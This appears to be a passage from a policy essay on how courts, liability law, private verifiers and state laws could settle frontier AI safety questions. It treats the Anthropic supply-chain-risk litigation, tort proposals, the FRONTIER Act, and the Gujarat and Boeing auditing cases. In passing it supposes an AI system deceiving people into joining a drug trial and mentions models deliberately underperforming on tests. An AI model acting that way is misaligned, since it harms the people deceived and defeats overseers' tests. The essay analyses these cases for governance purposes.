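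Both laws require officials to find in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The Pentagon could, for example, have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop using Claude. The courts treated this requirement very differently. Lin found only stock phrases in the record and no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by every main contractor. That is a sensible reason, but under *State Farm* it should count only if Hegseth gave it himself. The courts seem to have differed here over how much to defer to the government. According to CCIA, Katsas called for "more deference" on national security assessments, while Lin quoted a Supreme Court warning that national security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

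The D.C. Circuit does not defer on every national security question. In August it found that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai before listing it as a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the panel excused the lack of advance notice because the Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, let the company respond, and refused in June to reverse its decision. The D.C. Circuit could therefore treat Anthropic as having been heard, whereas Lin was reviewing a decision the Pentagon had made before hearing from the company.

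The judges' understanding of the technology probably explains the least about their disagreement. Lin and Katsas both understood that Anthropic changes Claude by training new versions, but they disagreed about how much being able to test and reject those versions protects the Pentagon. At the hearing, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a good reason to be careful with Claude, but it applies equally to its competitors.

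### Should deference follow expertise?

One proposal for such cases is that courts should defer to expertise but not to pretext. A judge would ask who assessed the technology, what they tested, whether they did so before the decision, and whether the agency gave the same reasons in court.

Michael's memorandum does badly on all four. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on Tuesday. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic while he was assessing it. He described no technical means by which Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and the government soon stopped defending the claim that it could. Michael said that his office had taken over AI risk assessments because of its expertise. It may well employ excellent engineers, but that is no reason to defer to a memorandum that shows no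 sign of their knowledge.

The proposal's main advantage is that judges can apply it without understanding neural networks. They are used to comparing dates and noticing conflicts of interest or changes in a party's story. It would also encourage officials to consult the testers at CAISI or the NSA before deciding, since a real assessment would help them in court.

It is harder to decide what kind of expertise should count. Whether Anthropic's leaders would secretly sabotage a model during a war depends on how particular people will behave, so it is not really a question for engineers. Weinberg would have called it trans-scientific. Military officials may know better than any judge how much doubt about a supplier an army can tolerate, and this is the best defence of Katsas's deference. But a court that defers for this reason should say that it is deferring to a judgement about trust, and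 should still check any technical claims that officials used to support that judgement.

Officials with bad motives can still be right about the danger. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his argument that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of its advocacy for those views. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events, partly because Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" on 24 February without calling it unsafe.

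Suppose careful tests showed that a model could shut down hospitals, and the official who banned it also hated the company. Lifting the ban to punish the official would put patients at risk. A court could instead leave the ban in place and order the agency to decide again, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing. Lin considered this for Anthropic but rejected it because the Pentagon's errors went beyond procedure and the government had not shown that her earlier order, which suspended the designation for five months, caused any harm.

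Agencies could also learn to disguise a pretext by waiting a few weeks and commissioning a longer report. In a 2022 immigration case, the Supreme Court thought six weeks was long enough for an agency to reconsider a decision in good faith. Such a report would be harder to fake if it had to include test results that the company's engineers could check. Sharing those results is often difficult in national security cases, but it would have been possible here, because the government filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

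## Could courts settle AI safety questions through lawsuits alone?

In the Pentagon cases, judges reviewed a decision officials had already made, but a victim can sue over harm without any official deciding first. If hackers use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital can sue the developer, and a judge or jury decides whether the developer must pay. Enough cases like this could set a safety standard for the industry without any regulator.

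The hospital could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If the law imposed strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm its model caused, however careful it had been. A government can also sue for a penalty if a developer breaks a statute.

AI companies already face many lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of their claims echo those Meta had recently settled. Character.AI, a chatbot company, has also settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). A settlement ends a case without a ruling on whether the product was safe enough, so other developers learn little from it about what the law requires.

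### How would a jury judge reasonable care?

AI developers already owe the public a general duty of reasonable care (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). The hospital would have to show that the developer breached this duty and that the breach caused the damage.

Under the best-known account of reasonable care, which Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter that blocks requests for attack software costs $3 million a year, and the attack on the hospital did $400 million of damage. If the filter would have cut the yearly chance of such an attack by two percentage points, it was worth $8 million a year and the developer was negligent to leave it out. A cut of half a point would have made it worth only $2 million, less than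 it cost, so the developer would not have been negligent. The developer's accounts show what the filter costs, but nobody can confidently measure how much it reduces the chance of an attack. Judges usually give jurors the vaguer instruction to ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, but jurors still face the same uncertainty.

Industry practice is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common. A developer therefore couldn't excuse itself just by showing that its competitors also skipped a test.

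Before trial, each side can demand evidence from the other, a process called discovery. The hospital could ask for the developer's test results, training records and internal messages, and its lawyers could question engineers under oath. The developer could ask for the hospital's security logs and find out why it had not installed a patch. As in challenges to agency decisions, a judge can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the evidence.

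The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, calls proof of negligence an "impossible burden" because developers make their safety choices in private. That overstates the problem, since discovery exists to obtain such evidence, though a small hospital might struggle to pay for it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, raises a more serious difficulty in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. The victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law not releasing the model doesn't count as one. A jury might therefore spend weeks on the model's filter without considering whether the developer should have released the model at all.

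### Making the developer pay regardless of fault

Strict liability avoids this difficulty. American law already applies it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Courts could add frontier AI development to the list, or legislatures could do so by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for states that want to pass such a statute.

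A court needs to know much less about the technology under strict liability than under negligence. The economist Steven Shavell (2008) explains in *Liability for accidents* that a court applying negligence must work out the right level of care and compare it with what the defendant did, while a court applying strict liability needs only to observe the harm. The developer then has to decide for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, knowing that it will pay if it is wrong. The court must still decide whether the model caused the harm, which could be hard if, for example, hackers used four different models and wrote some of the code themselves.

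Shavell adds that negligence law does little to limit how much of a risky activity people do. A developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to release fewer models. Courts also find it hard to include research in the standard of care, so a developer could escape liability without looking for better safeguards.

### What courts do better than regulators

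In a lawsuit, the opposing sides test each other's evidence more thoroughly than anyone could test the Commerce Department's evidence against Anthropic in June 2026. If a hospital sues a developer over an attack, and the developer's expert testifies that the model could not have carried it out, the hospital's lawyer can ask how many attempts the testers gave the model and with what tools.

Courts also do not need to set a compute threshold in advance. A jury would consider what the hackers' model had done, even though it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would also find it harder to capture the courts than a single agency. They face different judges and jurors in each case, the president cannot fire a federal judge over a ruling, and a victim needs no official's permission to sue. But developers can ask legislators to limit lawsuits. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois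 bill to restrict suits over large-scale harm if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the fullest case for relying on liability. Weil argues that regulators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that regulations can require only safety measures that already exist. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to invent better safety measures. A jury also decides after the system has failed, when everyone knows more about how it can go wrong.

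Weil recognises that no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so he would use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would be $10 million in total. If the jury also found that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

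Current law is an obstacle to the award Weil proposes. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's would be 200 times the ordinary damages. The amount also depends on a probability that the jury has to estimate. If the jury chose 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and no experiment could show which estimate was right. Weil rightly answers that regulators also have to estimate such risks, and must do so earlier and with less evidence. But an agency has to explain its estimate in writing, while a jury usually gives a verdict without reasons.

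The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before big ones. Weil concedes that it would work badly if developers expected few such warnings. Developers might also prevent small failures without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, so he would limit punitive damages to cases where the same precautions would reduce the risk of both.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

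Developers know most about their own models, which favours liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator that cannot tell one company's risks from another's has to set the same standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. But Shavell's analysis also allows for risks that only the regulator understands. The NSA, for example, may know what foreign hackers are planning, and an agency that tests every company's models can notice a danger that no single company would.

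One argument for regulation, at least for catastrophes, is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $1 billion. A precaution that cost $200 million and removed the risk would benefit society by $800 million on average. But a developer with only $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected liability is $50 million. If it cares only about money, it will skip the $200 million precaution. Victims may also fail to sue, which reduces its expected liability further.

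| Developer's assets | Expected liability if victims always sue | Expected liability if they sue half the time | Takes the $200 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| $300 billion | $300 million | $150 million | Only if victims always sue |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains why negligence law can sometimes do better here than strict liability. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $30 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it would reduce the $50 billion developer's expected payments by only $25 million, so the developer would skip it. Under negligence, if a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, taking it would save the developer the full $50 million in expected payments. But neither rule would persuade this developer to spend $200 million on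 a precaution.

Insurance could help cover losses that a developer can't pay, but a company with limited assets has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for the whole risk would be $1 billion, of which $950 million would cover losses the developer could never have paid anyway. Weil would therefore require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Developers would then pay before any accident, but someone would have to measure those capabilities, and no insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss on its own. Lyons (2025) warns in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special liability rules for AI would favour rich companies over start-ups. Compulsory insurance could well have that effect, although without it start-ups have the least to lose from a lawsuit.

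Whether anyone would sue depends on the harm. A hospital that loses its records knows it is a victim, but it may not find out which model the hackers used. A court could make up for untraced attacks by raising damages. If victims could trace only a quarter of attacks, fourfold damages would make the developer's expected payment the same as if every attack were traced, but they would also make it more likely that the developer could not pay. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and Weil accepts that courts cannot deal with some other harms at all, such as election interference, or a race in which one company's published model leads its competitors to be less careful.

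Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, but then they are expensive. Shavell's 2008 article puts the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. For frontier AI, relying on lawsuits instead of inspections would probably save little, because there are few developers to regulate and one catastrophe would cost far more than decades of inspections.

Shavell concludes that it is usually best to combine regulation and liability. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and liability gives companies that create more risk a reason to exceed it. If companies have too few assets to pay damages, liability adds nothing, and regulation must control the risk alone. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence law as the main basis for AI lawsuits, but still thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate and in some ways "actively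 perverse". Society relies on developers to discover what their models can do, but a test with worrying results creates evidence that a future victim could use against the developer.

Even Weil accepts that courts may move too slowly, and he asks legislatures to settle the liability rules before the first big case instead of leaving them to judges alone.

### Can judges tell good science from bad?

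A negligence case about a frontier model would depend on expert witnesses, and the judge decides which experts the jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable. Judges should consider whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether scientists generally accept it. Many states have adopted similar rules. Koehler (2019) calls this guidance "sensible, but vague", because a judge still has to decide how low an error rate should be.

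Even the best available AI evidence could do badly on this legal test. A model's score can change with the choice of tasks, as GPT-5's did, and AI tests soon become too easy for newer models. A strict judge might exclude the hospital's expert, and the hospital would then probably lose because it has the burden of proof.

Research gives reason to doubt that judges apply the *Daubert* test well. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. Most supported the role that *Daubert* gave them, but only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and about as few clearly understood error rates. The survey may understate how well judges do in real cases, where lawyers and experts would explain both ideas. But in an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave Florida judges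 different versions of a study, some with serious flaws such as a missing control group. The flaws made no difference to whether the judges would admit the study as evidence.

Judges seem to have become stricter about expert evidence since *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes a 2001 study of reported cases by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill. Reliability came up in 68 to 71 per cent of the cases in the four years before *Daubert* and in 76 to 89 per cent in the four years after, when judges were also more likely to find an expert unreliable. But stricter judges can still be wrong. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that earlier research found judges used error rates less than the other factors and had trouble understanding them. Experts can misunderstand error rates too. *Up to the Courts* quotes a judge who asked a forensic expert for his method's error rate and was told it was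 zero, because every defendant the expert had testified against had been convicted.

Mistakes in court also affect companies that were never at fault. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable verdicts discourage useful activity, so it can be worth setting safety standards in advance and reducing or removing liability for companies that meet them.

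### Neutral experts and specialised courts

Federal judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do. In a survey published by the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, about four in five federal trial judges said they had never appointed one. Many judges prefer to leave the evidence to the parties, and jurors may accept whatever a court's expert says.

Neutral experts appointed by a court can help settle a scientific dispute, but they may come too late, as they did in the litigation over silicone breast implants. Thousands of women claimed that implants had caused diseases of the immune system. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported two years later that the research did not support this claim. But the manufacturer Dow Corning had already filed for bankruptcy in 1995. An AI panel would need to work much faster, and it might struggle to find specialists who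 had never worked for a developer.

Congress could instead create a specialised AI court. The closest American example is the Federal Circuit, which has heard nearly all patent appeals since 1982. It made patent law more uniform, because the regional appeals courts had treated patents very differently from one another. But experience did not clearly make judges more accurate. Studies from the 2000s found that the Federal Circuit rejected about a third of trial judges' readings of patents, and David Schwartz, a law professor, found in 2008 that trial judges who had handled more patent cases fared no better on appeal. Critics have also accused the court of favouring patent owners, and in 2006 and 2007 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected two of its rules that had helped them. An AI court would be at greater risk of such bias, since the same few developers would appear before it repeatedly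 and would care a great deal about who its judges were.

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a different kind of body, later known as the "science court". Scientists on opposite sides of a dispute would state their factual claims and cross-examine each other. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, with no stake in the outcome, would then publish its view of the facts but make no policy recommendation. In the cyberattack case, the panel might report that the model can break into a certain type of hospital network once someone removes its safeguards, and leave others to decide whether to allow the release.

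A presidential task force recommended an experiment with a science court in 1976, but the government never set up a permanent one. Minnesota's governor tried to use one in a dispute between farmers and power companies over a high-voltage line, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. Critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values, and feared that an official verdict would end scientific debates too early. An expiry date on each finding would reduce the risk of ending debate too early. The panel would also need legal power to examine the model, which Kantrowitz's scientists would not have had on their own.

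### Problems with too many sides

Even a judge who understood the science perfectly might be the wrong person to settle AI safety questions. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in an essay published in 1978 that courts are badly suited to "polycentric" problems, in which each part of the answer affects all the others. In his example, a woman leaves her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying which should get what. The value of each painting to a museum depends on which others it receives, so a court cannot assign the paintings one at a time.

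Safeguards for a frontier model are a problem of this kind. If the hospital persuades a court to order a stricter filter, the filter may also stop security researchers from finding flaws in other hospitals' networks. Some customers may switch to a downloadable model with no filter. The researchers and the other hospitals are not parties to the case, so the judge may never hear from them.

Fuller conceded that almost every case has some many-sided elements, so the question is how many are too many. In 1976 the legal scholar Abram Chayes had pointed out that American judges were already supervising the reform of schools and prisons, with help from outside groups and court officials. More recently, Jeff King has argued that courts that avoided all such problems would have to give up much of their ordinary work, including tax cases. But the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability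 and Innovation* (1994) is more skeptical of judges who set up institutions to administer their own judgments: "Courts are not very good at acting like agencies."

How hard these cases are for a court depends largely on the remedy the victim seeks. A judge who orders a particular filter has to balance everyone's interests, but one who awards damages can let the developer decide what to change. Damages therefore answer Fuller's objection well for ordinary accidents, but only if the developer can pay them.

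### When the government wants a fine

Courts have also had a larger role in penalty cases since *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 in June 2024. The commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and fined him and his firm $300,000 after a hearing before its own judge. The Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, held that they had a right to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish and the claim closely resembled fraud, which juries have decided for centuries. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, warned that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose penalties in their own hearings.

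The ruling's effect on AI regulation could depend on how Congress describes an offence. If an agency fined a developer for lying about test results, the developer could probably demand a jury, since lying resembles fraud. A fine for failing to take "reasonable care" might also need one, because it resembles negligence. But Roberts distinguished a 1977 case in which the Court had let an agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules. He described those rules as more like detailed building codes than traditional legal claims. An agency might therefore be able to enforce a precise rule without a jury, such as a ban on the unlicensed release of a model that solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks.

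A jury can hear live witnesses and judge whether an executive is lying. It is less able to judge whether a benchmark was sound, and two juries could disagree about the same benchmark. *Jarkesy* concerned fines, so an agency could probably still decide without a jury whether to license a release, even if it had to go to court to fine the developer for lying about the tests.

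## Could independent private experts do the judging?

Two juries may disagree about the same benchmark, and CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees. Congress could avoid both problems by licensing private experts to judge frontier models and requiring developers to give them access.

The largest American developers have already accepted a weak form of independent judging. In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

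### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would choose the outcome it wants and license several private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Each developer would buy regulation from one of them. The private regulator would decide how to reach the outcome, and the government would check whether the outcome had been reached.

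For example, the government might require that no released model let an unskilled attacker shut down a hospital network. One private regulator might hire hackers to attack each model's safeguards, while another might monitor what customers ask the model to do. A developer could choose the cheaper or more convenient service, but the regulators are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government holds them all to the same goal.

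The scheme therefore works only if the government can tell whether a private regulator has met the goal. That is hard for rare disasters such as hospital shutdowns, because waiting for several to happen is not an acceptable way to learn which regulator was too lenient. In their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark accept that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

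### The verifier's job under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan adapted the idea in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill they introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require only the very largest developers to hire a group of private experts, which it calls an independent verification organization. These organizations would assess a developer and recommend changes but, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not give it orders.

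An applicant for a licence must describe its tests, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers fix problems, and who will do the work. A new under secretary of commerce can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

The under secretary must revoke the licence if the verifier's plan was misleading, its methods become obsolete or it loses its independence. A verifier also loses its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to record every weakness they find, and perhaps to pad their reports with trivial ones.

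The verifier reports to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are good enough. If new evidence undermines an earlier favourable report, the verifier must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the secretary of commerce, who can suspend the model, within 72 hours.

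In the cyberattack dispute, the developer could still release its model next month without waiting for the verifier. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendation, though later regulations might. But leaving the final decision to officials makes the scheme easier to defend in court, as it did for the telephone subsidy fund.

### What can a private verifier do better?

A private verifier can match the salaries developers pay because, unlike CAISI, it can charge its clients more. It can also replace an outdated test without months of public comment and hire a specialist firm for part of the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would remain responsible for whatever that firm did.

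Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects the bill to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. He argues that competition would keep verifiers good, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, also wants a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

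King is probably right that competition would make verifiers faster and cheaper. But developers may avoid a verifier with a reputation for strictness. King doesn't explain why the market would reward a verifier that delays profitable releases, so the incentive to be strict has to come from the threat of losing its licence.

### When the client pays

Whether the threat of losing its licence is enough to keep a verifier honest depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose it makes $4 million a year in profit from each client and expects each to stay for five years, so a client is worth $20 million. If it reports a serious gap in one client's safeguards, there is a 50% chance that the client will leave for a more lenient rival, so reporting costs it $10 million on average. If it keeps quiet and the government finds out, it loses its licence and therefore all its clients.

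If a verifier has two clients, its licence is worth $40 million, and it profits from staying silent unless the government catches at least one cover-up in four. With ten clients, the licence is worth $200 million, and catching one in 20 is enough to make silence unprofitable. These figures are invented, but most real verifiers would have few clients because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the government would have to check their work often.

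Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from claims over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since no testing company could pay for a catastrophe and few would enter the market if one mistake could ruin them. But under this bill, a dishonest verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence.

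The bill is also vague about conflicts of interest. It requires the under secretary to write rules making verifiers disclose their funding and examine the independence of their own staff and leaders. It is stricter about the auditors who check whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The section on verifiers contains no such rules, though verifiers have the more important job of judging whether the framework is good enough.

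Even an honest verifier can miss what a developer hides. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a right to unredacted records and let the government see their full reports, including any evidence cut from the public version. Anthropic, for example, cut some of METR's evidence from the public version. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, but one racing a competitor might think it well worth paying $10 million to delay access by ten days.

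A verifier with a right of access also can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists. An employee could tell it where to look, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticises the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Records can also help if developers make them as they work. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification.

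### Gujarat's chimneys

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year trial there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules required polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

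About half of the 473 factories in the trial kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution, with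 the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central pool. Chimneys are also easier to check than AI models. An engineer can repeat a smoke reading in a day, and a large gap between two readings suggests somebody cheated. But two honest tests of the same model can differ widely because the testers used different tools, as OpenAI's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. To repeat a verifier's test, a government would need the same model version, software and number of attempts.

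Random assignment would also be harder with five developers and three verifiers than with hundreds of factories. It might match a model with worrying biological skills to a verifier that specialises in cyberattacks. The under secretary could instead assign verifiers by expertise and rotate them every two years. This would still prevent developers from choosing their own verifiers, which matters most.

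The FRONTIER Act includes one part of the Gujarat system, since the under secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But developers still choose and pay their verifiers. Congress could fix that by charging developers a fee and paying verifiers from the proceeds. The bill already charges developers for registration, so this would be a modest change. The December accord has the same weakness, because the developers will hire the auditors.

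### Boeing's own certifiers

Private certification can also leave the government knowing too little to supervise it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers appoint some of their own employees to certify designs on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing had raised the maximum amount MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not know about the change or did not grasp its importance, so they did not examine MCAS closely.

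A House committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who certified designs for the FAA reported undue pressure. Congress responded later in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FRONTIER Act, because its verifiers would not be the developer's employees. But the FAA's lack of knowledge would be just as dangerous in AI. The under secretary has to decide whether every part of a verifier's plan is adequate, and needs people who understand the tests to do so. Without them, the government might approve a plan with no check for deliberate underperformance, and then accept every favourable report.

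### Should the government do the testing?

King would give CAISI much more money but no regulatory power. CAISI would develop trusted methods for measuring what models can do, private verifiers would assess developers, and other officials would handle licences and enforcement. He notes that an earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Developers may also be more open with CAISI if it cannot punish them.

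In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI argues that the government must initially provide this kind of assurance itself because no private market for it exists yet. If a healthy market developed, officials could gradually hand the work to approved private assurers. The government would still set the standards and keep the power to act when the assurers failed. ARI holds that no arrangement of private assurers can replace that authority.

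Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that private assessors would have to build their organisations from scratch, and that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent. Congress has not decided between private and government assessment. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised FRONTIER Act and a rival, the MONITOR Act, rely on private verifiers, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

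The two camps partly agree. King also wants the commerce secretary to be able to suspend a dangerous model, and ARI also expects private assurers to be useful eventually. They disagree mainly about who should do the routine testing in the first few years. King's case is weaker on this point, because competition cannot discipline verifiers until there are several good ones. But Khan's faster government system would need far more staff than CAISI has, and it would compete with the private verifiers for the same specialists.

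A public tester is not necessarily more independent than a private one, because it answers to a president who may want American AI companies to succeed. A private verifier might find it easier to report bad news if it had a legal right of access, were assigned its clients and were paid from a central pool. The government could then use its own smaller team to repeat some of the verifier's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

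### Which of the five questions?

| Question | Could a verifier answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the law cover this model? | It can check the count of operations, but officials and courts must decide what the law counts |
| Where does the line for cyberattack skill lie? | No, though it can report what models can do at each level of skill |
| Has this model crossed it? | Yes, if the law specifies the test and who benefits from doubt |
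| Do the safeguards suffice? | In part: it can attack them and estimate how often they fail, but it cannot know what attackers will try next year |
| How much remaining risk is acceptable? | No |

The FRONTIER Act nevertheless leaves the last question to verifiers. It defines acceptable protection as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would save 50 lives a year through better medical research but has a 1 per cent yearly chance of helping attackers kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, so on a simple count the model passes. Many people would still refuse that bargain, and might object even more to a private company accepting it for them.

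Two honest verifiers could also disagree. One might count only the expected deaths, while another might treat 1,000 deaths at once as much worse than 1,000 separate ones. A developer that could choose between them would hire the first. Congress could prevent this by setting a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, or by requiring the under secretary to set one after public comment. Verifiers would still have the hard task of estimating the probability, but they would no longer decide how much danger the public should accept.

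## How do American laws and bills divide the decisions?

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would make only some of the decisions, and Congress, the Commerce Department and the courts would make the rest. Other bills divide the decisions differently. None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, but California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models.

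### Three state laws and a veto

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the number of operations every year, subject to approval by a new expert board. The bill would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or similar disasters, and allowed the attorney general to ask a court to enforce the ban. Newsom objected that a law about the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

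A year later he signed SB 53, a much weaker bill that gives no official the power to stop a release. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which only the legislature can change, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation.

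In the cyberattack dispute, SB 53 would therefore settle only whether the law covers the model. The developer would choose the threshold for dangerous skill, run the test and judge its own safeguards. A court could penalise the developer for breaking a promise in its framework but could not rule on whether the promise was strict enough.

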